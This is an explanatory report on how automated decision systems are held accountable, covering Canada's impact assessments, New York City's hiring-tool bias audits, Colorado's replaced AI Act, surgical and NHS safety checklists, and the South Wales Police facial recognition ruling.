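Das and colleagues criticise the entries for their omissions. Almost a quarter (24.4%) do not specify data practices. Entries for some products from outside companies, such as the security software Darktrace, contain very little information about data sources or users, although some vagueness may be deliberate for security tools. Many entries describe tasks in which errors are inevitable, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning any limitations. Entries also seldom explain how staff learn to interpret the output or what to do when it is wrong. Das and colleagues conclude that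 the register presents AI systems as reliable tools and offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but cannot use the information to challenge it.

This criticism describes the entries fairly, but Das and colleagues studied only the register, not what happens in the departments, where staff may receive good training that nobody wrote down. A register entry is also much shorter than an AIA. A person who wants to challenge a decision needs the AIA, and the more serious problem is that the system may not have one.

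### What the government has changed

The government reviews the directive every two years. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended extending the rules to internal services, such as hiring, and testing the underlying models for bias as well as the data. The resulting amendments of April 2023 also required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. This lets the public learn about the risks before a system starts making decisions.

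The next review, the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), aimed to "increase and verify" departments' compliance. It proposed that the responsible senior official sign a summary for the Secretariat before launch, explaining how the system meets the directive, and that the Secretariat publish an overview every year. The tool's current guidance refers to two reporting duties where the 2023 text had one, which suggests that the signed summary made it into the final version. These summaries would give the Secretariat a list of systems to check against the published assessments. A signature does not prove compliance, however, and the hospital checklists in a later section show that a completed form can be far from actual practice.

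Two other proposals differ in how easily buyers could meet them. The first would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. A buyer could do this as easily as a developer. The second would require departments to check that the data used to train the system are relevant, accurate and up to date, whereas the 2023 text referred to data "collected for, and used by" the system. A buyer would have to obtain the training data from the provider, accept the provider's word or choose another product.

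Benoit Deshaies, who was responsible for the process at the Secretariat, told Kaye that the quality of the assessments had risen over the first five years, though it still varied. IT staff had often completed the early ones, and Deshaies doubted that technical experts without a background in law or human rights were equipped to do so. Assessments got better when lawyers and subject specialists took part. Deshaies's colleague Dawn Hall gave the immigration department as an example. Departments do not have to work with Deshaies's team, but Deshaies thought those that did produced more robust assessments.

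Deshaies and Hall were judging a process they ran themselves, and they gave no measurements. But their explanation is plausible, because a lawyer who knows what happens after an application is refused can answer many of the questions better than a programmer, particularly if neither has access to the model.

Some independent evidence also suggests that the published documents are useful. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia and a critic of the process, relies on the immigration department's assessments as the main public source about the systems that sort clients' applications. In 2024 the department published its assessment of a tool for work permits under a youth exchange programme, along with an analysis of the effects on different groups. Tao and other lawyers had previously requested such analyses with little success. From this one they learned that travel history,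 medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants.

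## Bias audits by employers in New York City

New York City asks employers to measure their systems' results, whereas Canada's questionnaire scores what a department writes about its system. The city's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The audits compare a system's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not require comparisons by age, disability or religion.

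The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains employers' duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it started using the tool. Ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for an accommodation under other laws, for example because of a disability, but they have no general right to a human reviewer.

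All these duties fall on the deployer, although most employers lease their tools from a vendor. New York had a practical reason for this because, as Wright and colleagues point out, a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product and share it with customers, but the employer remains responsible for having one.

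### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 45% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 45, or 0.67, and the men's is 1.

Under the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In this example, the tool would have to select at least 36% of the women to reach 0.8. The four-fifths rule is only a guideline, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has met its audit duty and may keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

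Calculating the ratio requires only the tool's decisions and the applicants' sex and race. Like the fairness gap in Goyal and colleagues' tests, it uses neither the tool's internals nor the true outcomes, so it cannot show whether the rejected women would have done the job well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

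Many hiring tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. The employer knows its cut-off and could calculate this ratio in minutes, but the law does not require it.

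### Audits based on other people's applicants

A small employer cannot learn much from its own figures. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the tool selects 9 men and 6 women, the ratio is again 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The city therefore lets employers use other data under the conditions in this table.

| Data in the audit | When the rules allow it | What it shows about this employer |
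|---|---|---|
| Its own past applicants | Always | How the tool treated groups among the people who applied there |
| Several employers' applicants, including its own | If the employer contributed data | An average, in which its own applicants may hardly count |
| Other employers' applicants only | If it is using the tool for the first time | Nothing yet, though it shows how the tool behaved elsewhere |
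| Test data | If the auditor finds too little historical data for a statistically significant audit | Depends on how somebody made the data |

Pooling employers' data can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose several employers contribute 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the tool selects 45% of the men and 42% of the women, a ratio of 0.93. One of these employers contributed only 100 men and 100 women, of whom the tool selected 45 and 30. Its own ratio is 0.67, but if the tool had selected 45 of its women, the pooled ratio would have risen only to 0.94. The pooled employers do not have to be hiring for the same kind of job. Pooled results are still useful to a first-time user, much as a crash test of the same model is useful to a car buyer. After a year of use, an employer with enough applicants has no good reason to rely on them alone.

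The agency has set no requirements for test data, except that the published summary must explain where they came from. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source for the rest. In some of the test data, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. An audit of random scores will find no bias, except by chance, whatever the tool does.

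When an audit used historical data, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that probably included results from the same analyses. The rules may permit this, but a job seeker comparing two of these employers could be looking at the same numbers for both.

Audits can also omit groups and individuals. The auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as a group of 199 in a pool of 10,000 applicants. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, employers left out 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly ratios for Indigenous groups. Many applicants never state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected lacked this information for some applicants.

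Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming, for each group in turn, that all the unknown applicants belonged to it. Under the worst assumption about how many of them the tool had selected, 70% of the impact ratios would fall below 0.8. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still large for audits that mostly reported ratios above 0.8.

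### Getting the data from vendors

Calculating an impact ratio does not require access to the model, but the vendor may hold the tool's results as well as the model. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, in the law's first months, who described how difficult it could be to get these results. One auditor called the vendor's cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get data. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access. The law gave auditors little leverage because it imposes no duty on the vendor.

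Some employers also did not collect applicants' ethnicity or gender because the information was sensitive, and then concluded that their tools could not be biased. The city forbids auditors to infer these characteristics, but interviewees said that some auditors still guessed them from names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were men because about half the country's population is male, so the audit's impact ratio could not show whether the tool was biased.

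Auditors also had considerable freedom in choosing data. One told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The agency does not approve auditors. Its guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer, but some employers initially had another department of their own company do the audit. The 17 interviews cannot show how common these problems were, and several auditors with published reports declined to take part. But most of the interviewees earn money from these audits, so they had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

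Several auditors also said in the interviews that the audit had started wider work on responsible AI, and one said it had given clients a shared document and vocabulary for discussing their systems. Selbst hoped that assessments would prompt this kind of reflection early, but in New York it came after the employer had chosen the tool.

### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit report.

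The study cannot show that 95% of these employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by a résumé scorer's output therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same scorer but gives a recruiter's rating equal weight does not.

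Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Where the students found no report, the employer may also have no such tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report somewhere the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. The employer, as deployer, knows how much its recruiters rely on the score, which is the decisive fact, but the provider and other outsiders cannot see it.

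Employers also have reasons to keep a bad audit private. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case. The penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year according to Wright and colleagues. A discrimination case can cost far more. Some auditors told the Groves team that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

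The published results fit this account. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail to meet that threshold. One employer had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have done so because it stopped using the tool, but it did not reply to the researchers.

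The results look worse in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, where 53% of audits have at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single report can contain dozens of ratios. Neither collection includes unpublished audits, so the published ones are not a sound basis for estimating how fair hiring tools in New York are.

At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply with the law, it does not use automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it uses them elsewhere. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, because no law requires the employer to publish the impact ratios of its human recruiters.

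### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarize it in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting, a firm that sells bias audits. The city relied mostly on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff tested this process by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

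Better phone lines would solve only part of the problem. The agency asks people who complain to name the tool and its type, which applicants learn from the employer, if at all. An employer that has decided its tool is not covered by the law sends no notice, so the people with the strongest grounds for complaint are the least likely to know they have any.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had posted the results. The agency's staff had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. These potential violations were visible in public documents, so the agency did not need access to a model to find them. But researchers at Cornell and the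 ACLU had listed the 32 companies because they had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in its investigations. These methods could settle whether the law covers a tool, because an investigator can ask recruiters how they use its score. But the agency declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints, to research why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

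A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over soon afterwards. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive agency with more money and staff, and a commissioner who brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission. The added money and staff weaken the agency's old argument about resources. Levine's strategy for AI relies on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October. But the agency's wider reputation for toughness is not evidence about hiring audits, and in August a legal review from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still treated the Comptroller's findings as current.

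The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notices about AI under its human rights law since January 2026. An employer cannot comply with a ban on discrimination just by publishing a table of audit results, but someone still has to discover the discrimination.

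### Colorado's impact assessments

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, went further than New York's law. It covered important decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and other necessities. Deployers of high-risk systems would have had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment every year, and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act was the closest American counterpart to the EU's duties on deployers, and it covered far more private companies than the EU's requirement for fundamental rights impact assessments.

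No deployer ever had to write one of these assessments. After attempts to amend the act failed in 2025, lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026 (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The company x.AI then challenged it in federal court, and the state's attorney general promised not to enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 act before it took effect (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless the x.AI case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

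The impact assessments, the risk programmes and the duty of reasonable care are gone (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Deployers' remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, they must tell people beforehand that an automated system will help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain it, describe how to request more information about the system and the data it relied on, and offer a human review on request.

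A deployer that cannot inspect its system can meet these duties more easily, because it can send a notice and arrange a review by itself. It may still need the provider's help to explain which data the system relied on. An individual explanation may show a rejected applicant which inputs counted, but it cannot reveal a pattern, such as a tool selecting 30% of women and 45% of men. Under the new law, the employer no longer has to check for such differences through an annual assessment.

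Colorado's new law also has a threshold like the one that caused trouble in New York. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision, and the deployer will be the first to judge whether it does. A company that concludes its recruiters barely look at the score would send no notice, and the applicant might never learn the score existed. But a company that gets this wrong risks more than it would in New York. Companies must keep records and face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, though only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

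## Checklists in hospitals: the surgical checklist and the NHS safety standard

Researchers who study impact assessments have mostly examined the documents, and have rarely been able to tell whether the assessments reduced harm to the people affected. The evidence on surgical checklists is better. Operating teams around the world have used a short safety checklist since 2008. Researchers have counted deaths before and after hospitals adopted it, and have compared completed forms with video of the same operations. Surgery is an easy case for a checklist, because staff can check almost every item by looking at the patient or asking a colleague.

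### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist check details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss, and the team confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that staff have counted the needles and sponges and labelled any specimen.

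*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports results from eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, that introduced the checklist. The study followed 3,733 patients before the introduction and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Much of the benefit probably came from changes in practice that the checklist prompted. Three hospitals had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were frequent. At the hospital that improved most, correct antibiotic use rose from 30% to 96% and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Yet no patient there received all six safety measures that the researchers tracked, either before or after the checklist was introduced.

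The checklist was also only one part of the project. Each hospital's management had to support it, and a local researcher had to lead the work. The project's leaders told that researcher where the hospital's practice was weak, provided a training video and visited the site. The study had no comparison hospitals, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. Complications fell by a similar amount whether or not a data collector was in the room, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

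From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical checklist, and the figure for the province never fell below 98%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 procedures from before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 from afterwards. The risk of death, adjusted for differences between the patients, was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

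The checklist may still have prevented some deaths in Ontario. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths among those 106,000 patients. The data are compatible with a benefit about twice that size, but not with the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues reported. Ontario may also have had less to gain, since 61% of the procedures were day surgery. In Haynes and colleagues' four high-income hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either.

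The other explanation is that Ontario's staff completed the form without doing all the checks. Ontario required no formal team training before public reporting began, although 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used an educational programme or special intervention. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health made this argument in the editorial that accompanied the study, and The Hospitalist based its headline on it, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a reply published by Longwoods, a health policy publisher, people who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's method and feared that the study would harm patients.

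Urbach and colleagues considered poor adherence a possible cause. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory, and where the risk of death fell only for patients whose checklists were fully completed. This supports doing the checks properly, but some of the difference probably reflects how ill the patients were, since teams may skip items when a patient arrives in a bad state. Ontario hospitals still have to report their use of the checklist to the government and the public, according to The Ottawa Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist*.

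### Recorded and observed completion

Several research teams have tested the records by watching operations. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and attributed it to the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. Colorado hospitals reported that the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested otherwise. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) then used 854 direct observations from ten hospitals and found that adherence fell short and differed between surgical specialties.

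The most precise comparison of checklist records with what staff did comes from a gynaecological operating room in Copenhagen that records video and sound. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched 45 operations from 2021 and read their electronic records. Staff had recorded 89% of the checklist items as completed, but the researchers could confirm only 47% on video.

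| Checklist item | Operations where staff recorded it as done | Operations where the researchers confirmed it on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the first cut | 45 | 45 |
| Site of the operation, before the first cut | 45 | 34 |
| Site of the operation, before the anaesthetic | 45 | 21 |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 42 | 15 |
| Risk of major blood loss | 31 | 2 |
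| Team members introduce themselves | 43 | 3 |

The 47% understates how careful the teams were, because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff counted the sponges aloud in all 45 operations, but often too early to qualify, and they checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) without announcing it. The last row, on introductions, has no such innocent explanation, because nobody can introduce themselves silently. In about 40 of the 45 operations, staff were recorded as having introduced themselves when they had not done so at the required time.

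The checklist appeared only on a computer screen, and only the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, could tick the boxes. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada. Several said that colleagues marked the checklist complete when it was not. One surgeon explained that a nurse who left it incomplete would have to tell a manager why the operation had gone ahead. Another said that doing some of the checklist counted as completing it.

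The interviewees also said that management had imposed the checklist on them, sometimes by memo, with little training or time to prepare. They said some surgeons refused to take part or were out of the room. But they also named benefits, such as better use of antibiotics and fewer mislabelled specimens. The 51 interviewees were recruited through more than 900 invitations, so they may hold stronger opinions than their colleagues, but their account fits the video recordings from Copenhagen. Møller and colleagues likewise conclude that proper use takes training, time and support from every profession in the room, and that staff need to feel that the checklist is theirs.

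Switching to an electronic checklist does not solve the problem. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian study of 212 blood vessel procedures, in which staff also reported completing more checks than they did. Teams skipped more items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one, although they communicated equally well, and they were less likely to complete the list when the surgeon was more experienced. Turley and Brindle point out that in ordinary audits the person who reports compliance belongs to the team under review and may feel pressure to report a good result.

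A deployer that fills in an assessment of its own AI system is in the same position. A hospital can at least correct for this easily, because a gap as large as the one in Copenhagen shows up after a handful of observed operations. A manager who watched ten of them would have learned more about team introductions than from a year of records.

### Two safety cases for one product

England's National Health Service (NHS) has had a similar duty for software for over a decade. Two standards are legally binding under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, which the EU AI Act would call the provider, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts the product into use, the deployer. Both cover digital products in health and social care, with or without AI.

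Each standard requires a clinical safety case, a method that UK regulators first used for nuclear power. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a research protocol, describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe for use in a particular setting. The evidence can include hazard analyses, design specifications and test results. The writer of a safety case has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than just record whether somebody followed a rule, as on a compliance form.

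Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, explain how the duties of manufacturers and deployers fit together. The manufacturer must identify, assess and reduce the clinical risks of its design, and revisit the analysis when it changes the product or learns of an incident. The deployer must do the same for its own circumstances, from introducing the product through updating it to retiring it. An NHS organisation must not buy a product without the manufacturer's safety case, which can be the same for every customer. It must also write its own safety case before it starts using the product. The manufacturer and the deployer each need a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety.

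Suppose a hospital buys software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The manufacturer's safety case should show how often the software drops a word such as "not", which can turn "not allergic to penicillin" into its opposite. The hospital's safety case should cover whether the doctor reads the draft before it enters the patient's record, how much time the doctor has to check it, and who else relies on the note. Without the manufacturer's figure, the hospital would have to measure the error rate itself by checking drafts against recordings of the consultations, if patients agreed.

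### What NHS organisations could produce

No central body checks compliance with either standard. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues therefore sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS hospital trusts, ambulance trusts and regional planning boards. Of these, 204 replied and 178 said how many digital products they used. Those 178 reported 14,747 products in total, counting a product once for every organisation that used it.

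Both safety cases existed for 17.3% of the products, only the manufacturer's for 8.7%, only the deployer's for 4.6%, and neither for 70.1%. These shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. In the median organisation, 25.6% of products had both. This is higher than the overall figure, which suggests that organisations with more products did worse.

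Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 products had no documented assurance. They counted 5,982 and assumed the same rate among products whose status the organisations had not fully reported. The true figure could be higher, because organisations disagreed about what to count. Hospital trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 products, and one organisation counted only its "five core" record systems.

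Like New York's missing bias audits, a missing safety case does not prove that nobody thought about safety. But here the organisations were reporting on their own files, and a hospital that cannot find its safety case cannot consult it after an update or an accident.

Organisations had no record of the manufacturer's safety case for about three quarters of the products. Getting this document is the simplest step, because a hospital can ask for it and refuse to buy without it. One organisation replied that it did not ask, because suppliers should provide the document by default, and that it kept no record either way. Another had asked, received nothing and put the systems into use anyway.

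Many of the products are old. A council of NHS clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that systems which had run for years without trouble probably carried less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reject this, and their best counterexample is QRISK2, a calculator that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. An error in the way one widely used record system passed data to it produced wrong scores from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Doctors saw every one of those scores, but a wrong risk score looks much like a right one, so years of use without apparent trouble are weak evidence that a product works.

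The survey also relied on organisations' own reports, left out general practices and social care, and did not count AI products separately. Oskrochi and colleagues did not read the safety cases, but they know of some that were barely adapted templates and others that organisations had copied from elsewhere without changing them for their own wards. The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly found institutions copying from their suppliers. Because some safety cases are this poor, the real share of products with a useful one is probably below 17.3%.

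Staff shortages explain part of this. Clinical safety officers told their own council in 2024 that their organisations did not understand the process, gave it too little capacity and lacked support from senior leaders, according to Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK*. The officers typically get 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, add that many clinicians learned of their legal duties only from an NHS England letter about AI voice tools. Both writers have commercial interests in this field. Size is a weaker excuse, since 13 organisations reported both safety cases for every product, and the largest had 50 products.

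NHS England is reviewing both standards. After 11 focus groups in 2025, it opened a survey on whether to replace them with other risk management standards, whether they should apply to medical devices and whether to add cybersecurity requirements, according to HTN, a health technology news site. In a 2026 follow-up analysis, the researchers who ran the compliance survey warned that the government's digital plans for the NHS risked "propagating patient harm at an unprecedented scale", as BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports. Revising the standards will not help much if nobody monitors or enforces them.

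The researchers' most practical proposal is a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety cases, along with a way for hospitals to share their own. Canada already publishes its departments' assessments. With a central database, each hospital would not have to ask manufacturers for their safety cases, and everyone with access could see which manufacturers had none to file. Hospitals would still need their own safety cases, because some risks depend on how each organisation uses the product. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* also takes this point from the 2026 analysis.

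### Checks that staff can make and statements they repeat

The surgical checklist and the NHS standards have both produced unreliable records, but for different reasons. A nurse asked to confirm that the pulse oximeter is working can look at it. A clinical safety officer filling in a form that asks whether an AI tool's training data included enough elderly patients can only repeat the manufacturer's answer. The ticked boxes look the same, but an observer in the room can catch a false tick about the oximeter, while nobody in the hospital can do that for the training data. An internal auditor could confirm only that the manufacturer's document exists and that somebody copied it correctly.

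If staff can make a check themselves, the hospital should give them time and training for it and sometimes watch them do it. If they can't, more training won't make their answer more reliable, and a tick is misleading. The form should instead record who made the statement, when, and about which version of the product.

Nurses can check indirectly whether instruments are sterile. They cannot see bacteria on a scalpel, but they can look at an indicator that changes colour when the steriliser has reached the right conditions. This takes a second, even though another department did the sterilising. An AI product could come with something similar, such as a set of test cases with known answers that the hospital runs after every update. Cases from the hospital's own patients would be better evidence, because the manufacturer might have tuned the product to the cases it chose. Staff would learn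 more from either set than from an accuracy claim in a brochure.

### Checklists for AI teams

Companies that build AI have tried checklists too, mostly for their own staff. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that fairness work often depended on individuals acting on their own initiative through informal processes. A checklist could give those people a recognised process to point to when they raised a concern. But it could also be misused if it did not match what staff needed, and its effect depended on the organisation's culture.

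Later research suggests that many such tools neglect power inside organisations. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found little guidance on handling it, for example when the person who sees a problem has less authority than the person who wants to launch. Similarly, some of Gagliardi and colleagues' Canadian interviewees described nurses who were too intimidated to speak up in front of surgeons. A hospital that asks staff to question an AI tool has to decide beforehand who may stop using it, and make sure nobody gets into trouble for leaving a checklist box empty.

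## Police facial recognition in South Wales

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had broken the law by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, though the court did not find that it was. The force had used the software on crowds since 2017 without checking whether it made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities. The supplier refused to disclose its training data, but the court ruled that the force could not just take the supplier's word about software it was unable to inspect.

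### From camera to officer

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with those of people the police are looking for. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, a 2020 Court of Appeal judgment, describes how the force used it. The force first compiled a watchlist for the day, mainly from custody photographs. Watchlists typically had 400 to 800 people, including suspects, missing people and some who were only of possible interest for intelligence purposes. Cameras on vans or poles then filmed everyone who walked past. NEC's NeoFace Watch software picked out each face, converted its features into numbers and compared them with those of every face on the watchlist.

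Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software raises an alert if the score reaches a set threshold. An officer then looks at the two pictures. If the officer thinks they show the same person, colleagues nearby may question, search or arrest that person. If there is no match, the system deletes the face immediately.

Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. The supplier usually suggests a value, but most systems let the police choose their own. A force can therefore change how often its system makes each kind of mistake without access to the model.

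On 21 December 2017 the force ran the system for eight hours in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff. The software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was in the street that day and went to court with support from the campaign group Liberty. He lost in 2019 and appealed.

### What the force knew about errors

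The force wrote an equality impact assessment in April 2017, saw no concerns in it that needed investigating, and never wrote another. Its main evidence in court came from one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed a year of alerts up to June 2018. Of 290 alerts, 208 were wrong. Of the people wrongly flagged, 98.5% were "white north European", compared with 98% of those correctly flagged, and Edgell concluded that there was no sign of bias.

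These figures could not show whether false alert rates differed by race, because nobody knew how many white and non-white people had walked past the cameras. The system deletes unmatched faces to protect people's privacy. About three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who were not white. If 100,000 white people and 500 others had walked past, the others would have had false alerts about three times as often as the white people. If there had been 5,000 others, they would have had false alerts less than a third as often.

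The figures for women had the same flaw. Of the alerts about women, 82% were wrong, compared with 66% for men. Edgell attributed part of the gap to two people with generic features, whom the software often matched to others. The gap could also have arisen because fewer wanted women than wanted men walked past, which would reduce the share of alerts about women that were correct.

Bridges's expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain of Michigan State University, explained that unbalanced training data can give a system a high error rate for some groups. He thought the force could not assess this risk without knowing the make-up of the data. Paul Roberts, who worked for a subsidiary of NEC, replied that the precise make-up, scale and sources of the data were commercially sensitive. He said only that the data had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities.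 The force learned this only because Bridges had sued.

### Two breaches with different causes

The Court of Appeal found fault with both the data protection impact assessment and the force's handling of its equality duty, but secrecy was relevant only to the equality duty.

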